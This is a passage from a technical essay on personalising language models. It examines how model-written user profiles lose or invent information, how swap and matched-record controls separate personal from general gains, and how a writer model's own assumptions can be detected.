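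These results suggest that inferred profiles could also make predictions worse, but they don't show that they will. The statements came directly from the users, and the model still did worse for many users. An inferred profile adds another source of error, because the model that writes it may misunderstand the user's choices. But it is based on what people do, so it could avoid the mismatch between what they say about privacy and what they decide.

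### What a summary leaves out

A short profile has to leave out most of the evidence. The email user's profile would read "prefers short emails" whether the user had picked the shorter email 4 times out of 5 or 40 times out of 50. Yet 40 out of 50 makes a preference for brevity almost certain, while 4 out of 5 gives only the 27 to 1 odds calculated earlier. The profile also omits the link between brevity and informality, which a judge model could detect from the five pairs.

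Liu, Wu and colleagues measured such losses in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise each user's full chat history from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of simulated users that records which preference the right answer to each test question depends on. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged that the summary included that preference, either exactly or in a more general form, in only 34.0% of cases.

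Liu and colleagues then used their system, AlignXada, to shorten each summary for a particular kind of task. On this benchmark, the shortened versions were about 41% as long as the full summaries, and 97.5% of their statements had support in the full summary. They kept 83.3% of the needed preferences that the full summary contained, so most of the loss occurred when Gemini first condensed the history.

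Much of the loss occurs because Gemini wrote the summaries without access to the questions. A summary of someone's life and tastes can reasonably omit that they dislike a certain kind of birthday message, but that detail matters when the request is for a birthday message, and the raw history would still contain it.

But missing preferences don't explain all the wrong answers. The summary contained the needed preference for 34% of the questions. A model that answered those correctly and guessed among the four options on the rest would score 34% + 66% ÷ 4, or about 50%. Qwen3-8B, the small model that Liu and colleagues used here, scored 32.5%. It scored only 32.9% when given the structured record used to generate the benchmark's user, even though that record often states the needed preference outright. A better summary would therefore have helped this model little, because the model also failed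 to use the information it was given.

### When a summary should still help

The case for a summary is strongest when the examples would take up too much of the prompt. In *CUPID*, eight conversations came to about 8,200 tokens, so 200 conversations of the same length would take about 200,000. A profile of a few hundred tokens fits in any prompt. In the PROSE experiments, using the profile took roughly a tenth of the prompt tokens needed for the user's past texts. Writing a profile costs something too, but only once. If it takes 60,000 tokens to write, and each use then requires 300 tokens where the examples would require 3,000, it pays for itself after about 22 uses. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

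Summaries may also help weaker models identify a user's preferences. Kim, Lee and colleagues had models summarise each conversation and then work from the summaries. When the models had to state the user's preference, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 29 to 42 for Mistral 7B, the smallest model. It fell from 56 to 53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because the summaries left out details that the stronger model could have used. When the models had to write a response for the user, summaries improved the scores of nine out of ten, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 7.2 to 7.6 out of 10. Summaries may therefore help a strong model apply a preference even if they make it slightly worse at stating one.

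A profile isn't always better than examples when the history is long, as Dai and colleagues found with film ratings. A developer can also select the relevant examples instead of summarising everything. In *CUPID*, supplying only the relevant conversations raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 score from 56 to 76, a far larger gain than summaries produced for any model. However, the selection was perfect because the benchmark's creators knew which conversations mattered. A real system has to estimate which conversations are relevant, and keyword matching would miss a preference expressed in different words.

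When a profile built from a long history predicts better than a list of recent items, the reason may be that text is a better format, or just that the profile covers more of the history. For example, Wanyan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models*, build profiles from the earliest 80% of each user's film, book or beauty-product history, while one of their baselines gives the model the user's most recent items instead. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to test a profile written from the recent items alone.

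If a developer does use a summary, it should suit the task. Liu and colleagues merged histories from two benchmarks, one of conversations and one of shopping, and had a model write a general profile from each combined history. AlignXada then shortened the profile for each of 13 tasks, to an average of 23% of its length. Scores rose by 3.8 points on average across three models, and improved in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, gained the most, 7.0 points on average. Its accuracy on professional emails rose from 47% to 59%.

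Selecting passages from the same profile by keyword, at a similar length, lowered scores by about 3.5 points on average. So the gain came from choosing and reorganising the right material, not just from shortening the profile. Part of the gain depended on the mixed histories, which gave AlignXada more irrelevant material to remove. On the two original benchmarks, the average gains were only 1.3 and 1.7 points. Liu and colleagues compared the shortened profiles with full profiles, not with the raw histories, so these results don't show that either kind of profile beats the examples.

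Wanyan and colleagues instead decide which traits to keep by changing one trait in the profile, for example by reversing it, and checking whether the model's decision changes. If it never does, they give the trait a lower priority or merge it with another. For the email user, reversing "prefers short emails" should change many predictions, while reversing "likes clear writing" might change none, because both drafts are usually clear. This test finds the traits that affect the model's decisions, but those traits can still be wrong about the user.

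A profile should also have an advantage on a new kind of task. Suppose the email user asks for a travel plan. Given only the five pairs of emails, a judge model would have to work out what they have in common and what that implies for an itinerary. A profile containing "gets to the point" already gives the model the common feature. It could also mislead the model, since a person who likes short emails may want a detailed itinerary. None of the experiments above compares profiles with raw examples on a kind of task that the examples don't cover.

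## Is the profile about this user or about users in general?

A profile can raise held-out accuracy without containing anything particular to the user. "Prefers clear answers that get to the point" fits most people, so it can correct a judge model that overrates long answers, no matter whose choices it came from. Examples can also help just by showing the model what the task is. A model that has to sort news articles into 15 fixed categories may not use the exact category names until it has seen some labelled articles, which could come from any user.

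The swap test separates these effects from personal ones. A researcher measures accuracy with no profile, with another user's profile and with the user's own, then splits the total gain in two:

own − none = (other − none) + (own − other)

The first bracket is the general part of the gain, and the second is the personal part.

Suppose 80% of users always pick the shorter of two emails and 20% always pick the longer one. Suppose also that every profile is correct and the judge model always follows it. Without a profile, the model guesses.

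| What the judge model has | Users who like short emails | Users who like long emails | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A random other user's profile | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| The user's own profile | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the 50-point total gain, 18 points are general and 32 are personal. For users who like long emails, the general part is −30 points, because a stranger's profile usually makes the judge pick the wrong draft.

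However, a developer who told the judge that everybody likes short emails would reach 80% without knowing anything about individuals. Personal profiles add only 20 points to that. The swap test gives 32 points because it compares the user's own profile with a stranger's, which is sometimes worse than a good general one.

### Comparing profiles with users' stated wishes

When people joined PRISM, they wrote one or two sentences about what they most wanted from a language model. To check SynthesizeMe's profiles, Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether a profile and one of these statements were a strong match. Profiles written by Llama 70B matched their own user's statement in 56.1% of cases, and a randomly chosen user's statement in about 46 to 47%.

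Profiles from the 8B model matched their own user's statement 50.2% of the time, and matched random users' statements at about the same rate. The difference is statistically significant but small. By Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds that the profile belongs to that user, rather than to a random one, by only about 1.2. Profiles from the 3B model matched their own user's statement only 26.5% of the time.

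Strangers may match so often partly because the profiles describe common wishes. Ryan and colleagues also sorted the Chatbot Arena profiles by theme. The largest groups were "Analytical Depth" with 93 profiles, "Structured Information" with 82, "Curious Learner" with 79 and "Accuracy and Precision" with 73. Humour had only 8. Many people would want depth, structure and accuracy from a chatbot, although Ryan and colleagues describe the profiles as diverse. The users' own statements may be just as broad, which would raise the match rate for strangers even if the profiles were specific. It is also unclear from the check whether the common content comes from what users share or from the writer model's assumptions.

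Comparing a profile with the user's own statement of their criteria can also make a good profile look like a failure. A user who consistently picks short answers may never have thought to ask for them, so a profile that correctly mentions brevity could fail to match the statement.

### What a scrambled profile does to a judge

In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese AI assistant. Each profile contains seven coarse facts drawn from logs, account details and device data: the user's age, life stage, region, schooling and phone price, how much they use AI, and how they tend to rate answers. These are background facts, not criteria inferred from choices. Seven assistants answered each request with and without the profile, and a judge model compared the two answers.

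When the judge had no profile, it preferred the answer written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. When it had the user's true profile, that share fell to 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 points towards the personalised answers. With a scrambled profile, the shift was 57% smaller.

Hong and colleagues don't explain how they scrambled the profiles. They may have given the judge another user's profile or mixed up the seven facts at random. Either way, the judge would get something that reads like a profile but doesn't describe the user. About 4.4 of the 7.7 points therefore depended on having the right profile, and the other 3.3 came from having any profile. The contribution of the right profile could be somewhat larger than this, since a scrambled profile can still be partly right. For example, 65.6% of the users seldom or never rate answers, so another user's profile would often be correct about that.

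The personal part made up 66% of the shift for people who often rate answers, both favourably and unfavourably, but only 34% for people who hardly ever do. None of these figures measures accuracy. The users never compared the two answers, so the shift isn't evidence that the judge moved closer to what they would have preferred.

A second test in *UXBench Pro* does measure accuracy, on 800 pairs of answers with the user's preference inferred from logs. The judge got 76.9% right without a profile and 81.9% with one. An empty placebo profile changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facts in the real profile changed it by 7.3 points, which shows that the judge used the content. But a reversed profile describes someone as unlike the user as possible, so reversal is a much more extreme change than swapping in a random user's profile.

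Ten human annotators judged the same pairs without seeing any profile and were right 82.7% of the time on average, about as often as the judge was with the profile. The profile helped most on pairs that differed in how well they suited the user's preferred style, raising the judge's accuracy from 62.0% to 76.0%, but the annotators reached 80.7% on those pairs without it. Some of the gain may therefore have made up for the judge's weakness at predicting what people in general like.

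### When a stranger's history does harm

A stranger's profile helped on average in the email example, but in practice it can be worse than no profile, and the swap test then greatly overstates what the user's own data add. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using a task from LaMP, a widely used set of personalisation tests. The model sorted a news article into one of 15 categories, given six of the user's earlier articles as history. Their system compresses the history into vectors instead of writing a profile, but the conditions ranked in the same order when they supplied the histories as plain text.

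| History the model had | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and wording | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, with a model trained to work without history | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None, with a model trained to expect history | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

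A simple swap test would give a personal part of 10.1 points. But a model trained without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than one trained with the user's own. The general part was −7.9 points because the random history misled the model, mostly because it was about other subjects.

The table also contains two versions of "no history". Removing the history from a model that has learned to rely on it lowers performance by 4.8 points, about twice the real benefit of having it. The same problem could affect any model trained with profiles in its prompt. A language model that researchers only prompt has no such dependence, though adding or removing a profile could still affect whether it answers in the right format.

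To see what the model took from the articles, Romanova and colleagues replaced each one with its category label. The user's own labels still outperformed a random user's by 8.7 points, which was 86% of the original gap. The user's own history also helped only with articles in a category that already appeared in it. The topics a person writes about are facts about that person rather than evaluation criteria. The equivalent for emails would be a profile that helps only because it mentions that the user often writes to suppliers.

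Nearly all these users also appeared in the training data, so the model could have already learned something about them. When Romanova and colleagues kept half the users out of training, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users in the training data and 0.65 points for the rest. The interval for the second figure runs from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may be no lead for users left out of training. Swapping in a random history still lowered the score for those users by 7.9 points. A random swap can therefore cause a large drop even when there is little or no evidence that a user's own history works better than a similar user's.

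A small trial on tagging films produced almost the reverse pattern. For unseen users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with no history. A random user's history therefore added about 4.5 points (the general part), and the user's own added another 0.4 (the personal part). The trial used a single training run. It also had no model trained without history, so some of the 4.5 points may only reflect the disruption of removing history from a model trained with it. On four other LaMP tasks, including choosing citations and writing headlines, a user's own history and a random user's gave nearly the same results.

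The news task results don't show that the small average effect hides large benefits for a few users. The top tenth of users seemed to account for about half of the total effect, but each user had only about five test articles. When Romanova and colleagues redistributed the results among users at random, the effect was almost as concentrated.

Eldagla and colleagues fitted numerical preferences to chatbot users, then tested whether a person's own preferences predicted their held-out choices better than another person's did. For simulated users, the person's own preferences did 40 points better. For real users in PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. Fitting preferences to five pairs from each new Community Alignment user made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the same shared preferences for everyone.

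A swap test also gives zero if the method produces nearly the same description for everyone. The fitted preferences for real users were close to the shared ones, so swapping them could hardly change a prediction. Similarly, if a writer model gives everyone the written profile "values clear, well-structured answers", the personal part will be zero however much the users differ.

### Replacing one record at a time

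A better control would give the model a stranger's record on the same subject. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a control into ENOUGH, a system that chooses which of a user's past records to include in a prompt. A record usually pairs a situation with what the user did, such as an article and the headline the user gave it. For each record, the system looks for three from other users that are similar in subject, length, date and relevance to the current request. The matching ignores what the users did, so it can't directly select strangers who made the same choice.

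The system then tests one record at a time and keeps the others fixed:

G(x) = L(R + x) − L(R)

personal value of d = max(0, G(d)) − [max(0, G(m₁)) + max(0, G(m₂)) + max(0, G(m₃))] / 3

Here d is the user's record, m₁ to m₃ are similar records from other people, and R is the rest of the prompt. L is the average log probability per token that the model assigns to the text or label the user produced, and G(x) is how much L rises when record x is added to the prompt. The personal value is the gain from the user's own record minus the average gain from the other people's records, with any loss counted as zero.

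Suppose the model is writing the email to the supplier, and the record is the user's earlier request for a missing file. Adding this record to the prompt improves L by 0.10. Using other people's requests for missing files instead, two improve L by 0.06 and 0.03, and a third worsens it by 0.02. If the loss counts as 0, their average gain is (0.06 + 0.03 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.03, so the personal value is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. The other 0.03 comes from having any email of this kind in the prompt.

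Counting losses as zero prevents the problem in the news test, where a harmful replacement made the user's own history look more valuable. ENOUGH averages the personal values of all the records in the prompt and gives no credit if the user's records as a whole give worse results than using no records. During training, it learns to prefer records with a high personal value. When Liu and colleagues removed this preference, its output quality fell significantly.

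They then measured how much of the gain over an empty prompt survived different replacements.

| What the prompt contains | Gain in L over no records | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own records | 0.041 | – |
| A matched record from another user | 0.024 | 41% |
| A random record from another user | 0.012 | 71% |
| Another user's whole set of records | 0.005 | 88% |

A gain of 0.041 means each token of the user's real text became about 4% more probable on average. With a matched replacement, the increase is about 2.4%. The estimated personal share of the gain ranges from 41% to 88%, depending on the control. Even at the lowest estimate, the remaining 59% may be partly personal, because the user's other records can still contribute personal information if they stay in the prompt, as they do in the formula.

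In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the user's own records but shuffled the user's responses among the situations, so that a headline might appear with the wrong article. The gain fell to 0.018, lower than with a matched stranger's record. Having the user's subjects and wording in the prompt is therefore not enough to produce the full gain. But mismatched headlines are also bad examples of how to write a headline, so part of the loss is probably not specific to this user.

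The effect on the finished outputs was small. With quality using the user's own records set to 100, a matched replacement scored 99.1 and a complete swap scored 98.0.

Liu and colleagues also had three annotators compare ENOUGH's headlines and paraphrased tweets with those of PURPLE, another system for selecting records, on 200 examples of each kind. The annotators judged ENOUGH's text more consistent with the user's style in about 61% of cases and less consistent in about 18%, with the rest tied. Both systems used the user's own records, so the ratings suggest that ENOUGH selects better ones. They don't show whether readers can tell a text based on the user's records from one based on somebody else's.

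### Matched users may share the taste

People who write about the same things may also have the same preferences. Suppose accountants like short emails and lawyers like long ones. An accountant's email about an invoice will usually match another accountant's, and replacing one with the other will change nothing. The control would then give a personal value of zero, even though the accountant's profile is correct and a lawyer's profile would be wrong for them.

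This objection is sound, and it is stronger when the matching follows the user's behaviour more closely. *Less Is Personal* matches only on the situation, so it understates the personal part to the extent that subjects predict tastes. The closest control in the news test selects other people's articles with the same categories as the user's own, and categories are what the model has to predict. The model therefore gets much of the user's past behaviour through other people's articles, and the remaining lead of 0.9 points probably underestimates what is personal. Romanova and colleagues acknowledge that their matched histories can't separate a user's identity from preferences that several users share.

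Missing matches may also lower the estimate. Liu and colleagues found three suitable replacements for 87.5% of the records and left out the rest. A record with no close equivalent may come from an unusual user, for whom personal information could matter most. But imperfect matches can raise the estimate, because any remaining difference in subject counts as personal. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of a replacement on one model and do not claim that the user's preferences caused it.

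A zero for the accountant is misleading if a developer wants to know whether the profile is true of that user. But it is informative if the developer is deciding whether to collect each person's choices, because one profile for all accountants would work equally well and require far less data from each of them.

The best way to avoid the objection is to compare the user's own profile with the best single profile for everybody. The result doesn't depend on which stranger's profile is swapped in, and a profile still gets credit for a taste that some users share and others don't. In the opening example, the difference is 20 points. In the closest equivalents among the experiments, it is much smaller: 2.3 points in the news test, about zero for the numerical preferences that Eldagla and colleagues fitted, and at most 1.4 points when Ryan and colleagues added profiles to a shared reward model.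 All three used trained models, which had already learned what people generally choose. For a judge model that is only prompted, a developer could write one profile from many users' pooled choices, give it to the judge for every user, and count as personal only the accuracy that individual profiles add.

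## When does a profile report the model's assumptions instead of the user's tastes?

A swap test can show that part of a profile would suit anybody, but not whether that part reflects what most people want or what the writer model assumes. Profiles can go beyond the evidence in different ways. If the email user's profile says "works in a busy sales team", that is an invented fact, because none of the emails mentions the user's job. "Is young and therefore likes a casual tone" is a stereotype, inferred from one cue, such as the greeting "Hi Marc", and the model's associations with a group. "Appreciates well-organised messages" could come from the model's own bias towards organised text, if it has one and the user's choices give no evidence about organisation.

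An invented job in a profile will rarely change which of two drafts a judge model picks, but an assistant could write it into an email. A stereotype will be right about many people who share the cue that prompted it and wrong about the rest. The model's own taste is the hardest of these faults to notice. A sentence saying that the user likes organised drafts changes no predictions if the judge model already favours them, and most users would agree with it if asked.

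### Inventing things about people

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models make unsupported claims about a person. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people. One person was a software engineer in Seattle who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a coffee. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as writing a dating profile or choosing a birthday gift. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, identified every claim about the person, 143,616 in all, and sorted them into four classes.

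| Class | What supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The person said it | Enjoys rock climbing, from someone who said they loved a climbing trip |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what they said | May be a night owl, from someone watching anime at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotype | An association with a group | Has a modern, functional apartment, because they are a software engineer |
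| Fabricated | Nothing | Wants a partner who loves adventure, from someone who climbs and has a cat |

Sun and colleagues call the last two classes over-inference. A claim that the three facts don't support counts as over-inference even if it happens to be true of the fictional person. This is the right standard here, because a lucky guess still comes from the model's assumptions. One human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

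On average, 31.1% of a model's claims were fabricated and 10.5% were stereotypes, for a total of 41.6%. The total ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5%. It varied more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Fabricated | Stereotype | Total over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the person's home | 38.0% | 19.8% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 40.4% | 7.8% | 48.2% |
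| Say what stresses them most | 30.7% | 9.1% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 28.5% | 10.2% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 24.0% | 4.5% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 18.3% | 8.8% | 27.0% |

Describing an unfamiliar home requires inventing details, and a letter of recommendation has to mention achievements. The prompt also told the models to be specific and personalised. The scoring was strict too, and counted the claim that a person was planning a weekend trip as fabricated even though the person had just asked for a weekend itinerary.

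When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, with reasons, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. That request is much closer to what a writer model does, so the earlier figures don't mean that 40% of a typical profile is made up. The comparison is rough, because a claim can be unsupported without being incorrect, and three plain statements are easier to interpret than five choices between emails. But it suggests that models do much of their inventing later, when they have to produce something for the user and fill the gaps in what they know.

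### Why a model's own check can mislead

Asking a model to check its own claims may not be a reliable way to detect over-inference. Sun and colleagues asked each model to sort the claims in its answers into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B labeled the smallest share as over-inference, 13.0%, although the judge found the most in its answers. Kimi K2.5 labeled the largest share, 58.2%, while the judge found 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge. But the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and Sun and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory.

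Models seem to differ in how strictly they apply the labels. A lenient model calls nearly all its inferences reasonable, so its low score reflects its standards more than the quality of its answers. A developer who picked the writer model with the lowest self-reported score could therefore end up with one of the worst.

Self-checks are more useful for comparing answers from a single model, because its standards are roughly constant. When one answer had an above-median share of over-inference and another had a below-median share, Qwen3-8B's self-check ranked the two correctly 58% of the time and Qwen3.6 Plus's did so 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could therefore use a good model's self-check to decide which profiles to examine first, but not to decide that a profile is sound.

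### One description for a child and an expert

Even without inventing facts, a writer model can produce a profile with little information about the user. In *POPI*, each simulated user wanted scientific explanations at one of five levels, from elementary school to expert, and an untrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters received four preference pairs from each user. For a user who wanted explanations fit for a child, the untrained model wrote that the preferred responses use "formal and structured language". It wrote much the same for a user who wanted expert-level explanations. After training, it described "child-centric language and simple definitions" for the first user and technical jargon for the second.

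GPT-4o compared answers written with trained or untrained summaries against answers written with no information about the user. It chose the answers based on trained summaries 63.8% of the time. It chose those based on untrained summaries 47.4% of the time, so the untrained summaries gave no measurable benefit. The untrained summaries averaged about 540 tokens and the trained ones about 50, but untrained summaries of about 80 tokens did no better (47.5%), so length doesn't explain the difference.

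The summaries for the child and the expert are selected examples, and *POPI* doesn't measure how similar the untrained model's summaries are overall. Part of the problem is that the model writing the summaries is small. When eight other models wrote the answers, summaries from an untrained 90-billion-parameter Llama won 64.0% of comparisons on average, compared with 55.8% for the untrained small model and 70.8% for the small model after training.

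Training on other people's choices may also have replaced one set of assumptions with another, a risk for any model trained this way to write profiles. The data contained only five kinds of user. The trained summaries for an elementary school child and a preteen both begin with child-centric language, simple definitions and basic analogies. An adult who likes simple explanations could get the same description.

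### Writing a profile from no examples

The most direct way to find the writer model's assumptions is to ask it for a profile without giving it any examples. If it writes "values clear, concise messages" about an unknown email user, the same words in a real user's profile are weak evidence of that user's tastes, because the model would probably have written them anyway. The description may still be true, and the user's choices may support it.

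Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, ran a numerical version of this test. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model, to estimate a person's trade-offs before it was given any of that person's choices. For a Swiss traveller, for example, it estimated how many francs the person would pay to save an hour. They then used a formula to turn these estimates into predictions of real choices from seven surveys, with 100 test users in each. In one condition, the model received only the task and a generic description such as "a Swiss intercity traveller". In another, it also received facts about the individual. The table shows the share of choices predicted correctly in each condition and under a prior that assumes nothing about what people want.

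| Choice | Uninformed prior | Model knows the task | Model also knows facts about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Everyday trips in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| New cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| Petrol or electric car, US | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% |
| Beer, US | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% |

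The facts about the person raised accuracy in three surveys and lowered it in four. They helped most in London, where they included whether the traveller had a driving licence, a household car or a free travel pass. These facts limit how someone can travel or change what a trip costs. For credit cards, the model had only the customer's age, gender and income, and accuracy fell by 3.2 points, more than chance would easily explain. Arcanjo and colleagues don't trace the cause, but we would expect such a drop if the model drew stereotypes from weak cues.

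The middle column shows that none of the 12-point gain for credit cards comes from knowing the person. A developer who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute the gain to the personalised prior.

### Reversing the choices

Another test is to swap the chosen and rejected items in every pair and generate a new profile. With the email choices reversed, the user appears to have picked the longer, more formal draft four times out of five, so the new profile should describe someone who likes length or formality. Any claim that appears in both profiles, such as "values clear messages", probably comes from the model.

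If the model can attach odds to a criterion, the reversal also gives a measure of its prior. Take the earlier calculation, in which a model started at 9 to 1 for detail and five choices multiplied the odds for brevity by 27. The real choices leave the odds for brevity at 3. The reversed choices divide by 27 instead, which leaves them at 1/243. The factor of 27 cancels when the two results are multiplied:

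prior odds = √(odds after the real choices × odds after the reversed choices) = √(3 × 1/243) = 1/9

Dividing the two results instead of multiplying them, then taking the square root, gives the strength of the evidence, √(3 ÷ (1/243)) = 27. This calculation assumes that users make mistakes equally often in both directions. A written profile contains no odds, so a developer would have to estimate them from the predictions of a judge model, which has its own prior.

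In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) told a model which of two responses a user had chosen and asked for a one-sentence description of such a user. They then repeated this with the rejected response presented as the user's choice. They used nine models and 300 pairs from each of four collections, which covered advice questions, Reddit posts, chatbot conversations and memory aids for learning vocabulary. GPT-4o read each description and predicted which response that user would prefer.

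Given descriptions written by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended response 91% of the time, and its accuracy differed by only 6 percentage points between the original and the reversed choices. Three PhD students rated 80 descriptions from two models. They found the descriptions plausible for both the original and the reversed choices, but expected those for the reversed choices to fit slightly fewer people.

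The descriptions followed the choice the model was given, which is encouraging, because a model that wrote only from its own assumptions would have described the same user both times. But like the profiles written from random choices, this result also shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of the user's true reason. If a good explanation is almost equally likely to exist for either choice, finding one barely changes the odds that it is the true reason.

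The experiment also hints that a model's own taste may affect how it judges profiles. In the collection of advice questions, annotators had tended to choose detailed answers. Descriptions of people who would choose these answers used words like "meticulous", while descriptions of people who would choose the rejected answers used words like "to-the-point". When GPT-4o judged which of the two descriptions was better, it favoured the one for the chosen answer clearly more often, though it showed little preference on the other collections. If developers use a judge like this to select profiles, a user who likes short emails could get a worse profile than one who likes long ones.

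Reversing one pair is an easy version of the test, because the choice is explicit and nothing contradicts it. When several choices conflict, the writer model can more easily treat the ones that don't fit its prior as mistakes.

### Giving the same examples to two writers

A developer can also give the same examples to two writer models. If one writes "prefers short emails" and the other "prefers a friendly tone", at least one has added something the choices don't establish. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models trained on similar data may share assumptions.

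Arcanjo and colleagues gave identical prompts to eight writer models for a survey on Swiss travel, and to seven of them for surveys on US cars and credit cards. The prompts contained facts about each person but none of their choices. All but one model came within 2 points of Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Swiss travel and within 4 points on the other two surveys. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, produced implausibly large sums of money and lost 5 to 6 points on travel and cars. Different writers can therefore perform alike before they see any choices, so similar results after they see the choices are weak evidence that the profiles come from the user. Similar accuracy doesn't prove, however, that the models attributed the same preferences to each person.

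Comparing two writers is therefore good for finding errors like Gemma's, but not for finding assumptions that all the models share. Testing for those requires users whose tastes differ from the models' assumptions.

### Predicting someone who disagrees with the model

*Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) describes such a test, with another model in place of the user. In the game, players complete a sentence with one of their cards, and a judge picks the funniest. GPT-4o was the judge, and Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict which of two cards it would pick. Winter and Lakhany first had both models choose between many pairs of cards, showing each pair in both orders. They kept only 244 cases in which each model had a stable preference and the two disagreed. They set aside 97 of these as possible examples and tested Opus on the other 147.

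| What Opus had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A request for the card it found funnier | 0.7% |
| A request to predict the judge's choice | 19.0% |
| The same request, naming GPT-4o as the judge | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's past choices | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o's past choices and its reasons for them | 82.3% |

There were only two cards, so every wrong prediction was the card Opus preferred. When asked to predict GPT-4o's choice, Opus gave its own 81% of the time. This is the clearest measurement here of a model attributing its own taste to another. Instructions to think about the other person reduced the error only a little, and examples reduced it much more. Adding the reasons helped further, presumably because they contain information that the choices alone don't. Even with both, 18% of the predictions matched Opus's taste instead of GPT-4o's.

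These percentages don't show how often the problem would occur with an ordinary user, because the cases were selected for disagreement between the model and the user. Where the two agree, the model's own taste gives the right answer.

The gain from examples may also overstate how well Opus inferred GPT-4o's sense of humour. The examples and the held-out choices all came from cases where the two models disagreed, so GPT-4o had rejected Opus's favourite in every one. If Opus picked up this pattern, it could have predicted nearly every choice by reversing its own preference, without learning anything about GPT-4o's humour. Opus could also have learned which cards GPT-4o tended to choose, because the materials contained only 32 answer cards and each appeared in about 15 of the 244 cases on average. A fairer test would include cases where the two models agree and use new cards for the held-out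 choices.

With human users, a developer could first predict everyone's choices using a profile the model wrote without seeing any examples, then report accuracy separately for the people whose choices it predicts worst. If profiles based on users' own examples raise average accuracy but not accuracy for this group, the gain probably comes from better general assumptions.

Models may make unsupported claims less often about unusual people, though. A third of the fictional people in *The Personalization Mirage* defied stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The models over-inferred in 37.0% of their claims about these people, compared with 44.8% for people who fit a stereotype, and all 12 models showed the difference. This may be because an odd combination of facts doesn't point to a familiar group. But the stereotypes the models still apply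 are more likely to be false about somebody who defies them, so these profiles aren't necessarily more accurate.

### When assumptions are worth having

A prior that points in the right direction can help, as the earlier odds example showed. When the language model had facts about each person, its prior beat the uninformed prior on all seven surveys, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gain, on London trips, is partly because the uninformed prior scored 21.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Compared with guessing, the gain there is 37 points.

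Arcanjo and colleagues also had the same language model predict choices directly from its prompt. Without any past choices, this was up to 18 points less accurate than using the stated trade-offs. With the person's past choices in the prompt, it was up to 17 points less accurate than updating the prior with the same choices, and it was never significantly better. So a separate prior and a formula for updating it can predict choices more accurately than raw examples in a prompt. But the model was fairly small and ran with its reasoning mode off, and survey choices with a few measurable attributes suit the formula. A stronger model choosing between emails might do better with the raw examples.

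The prior can replace only a small amount of data about other people. Arcanjo and colleagues compared it with a statistical model fitted to surveys of different sizes. On log-loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the prior matched a model fitted to between about 6 and 38 people. On accuracy, it matched a model fitted to about 6 people at most, except for beer, where it matched one fitted to about 65.

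Facts about the individual contributed little of this value. Measured by log-loss, the prior written without them was worth about as much on five of the seven surveys. The exceptions were Swiss travel, where its value fell from 10 people to 6, and beer, where it fell from 38 to 22. The language model therefore contributed mostly knowledge of how people in general make such choices. This knowledge is useful for a new product's first users, as long as nobody mistakes it for knowledge of a particular user.

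### How evidence can overrule the prior

*Agentic-Priors* takes the centre of its prior from the trade-offs the language model states. The prior's spread determines how easily the person's choices can move the estimate. Those choices update the prior by Bayes' rule, using a formula that extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options.

A version with one preference shows how this works. Let β be how much the email user values shortness, so that the user picks the shorter draft with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). The prior is a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s. After n choices, of which k were short, the most probable value of β satisfies

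(β − m) / s² = k − n / (1 + exp(−β))

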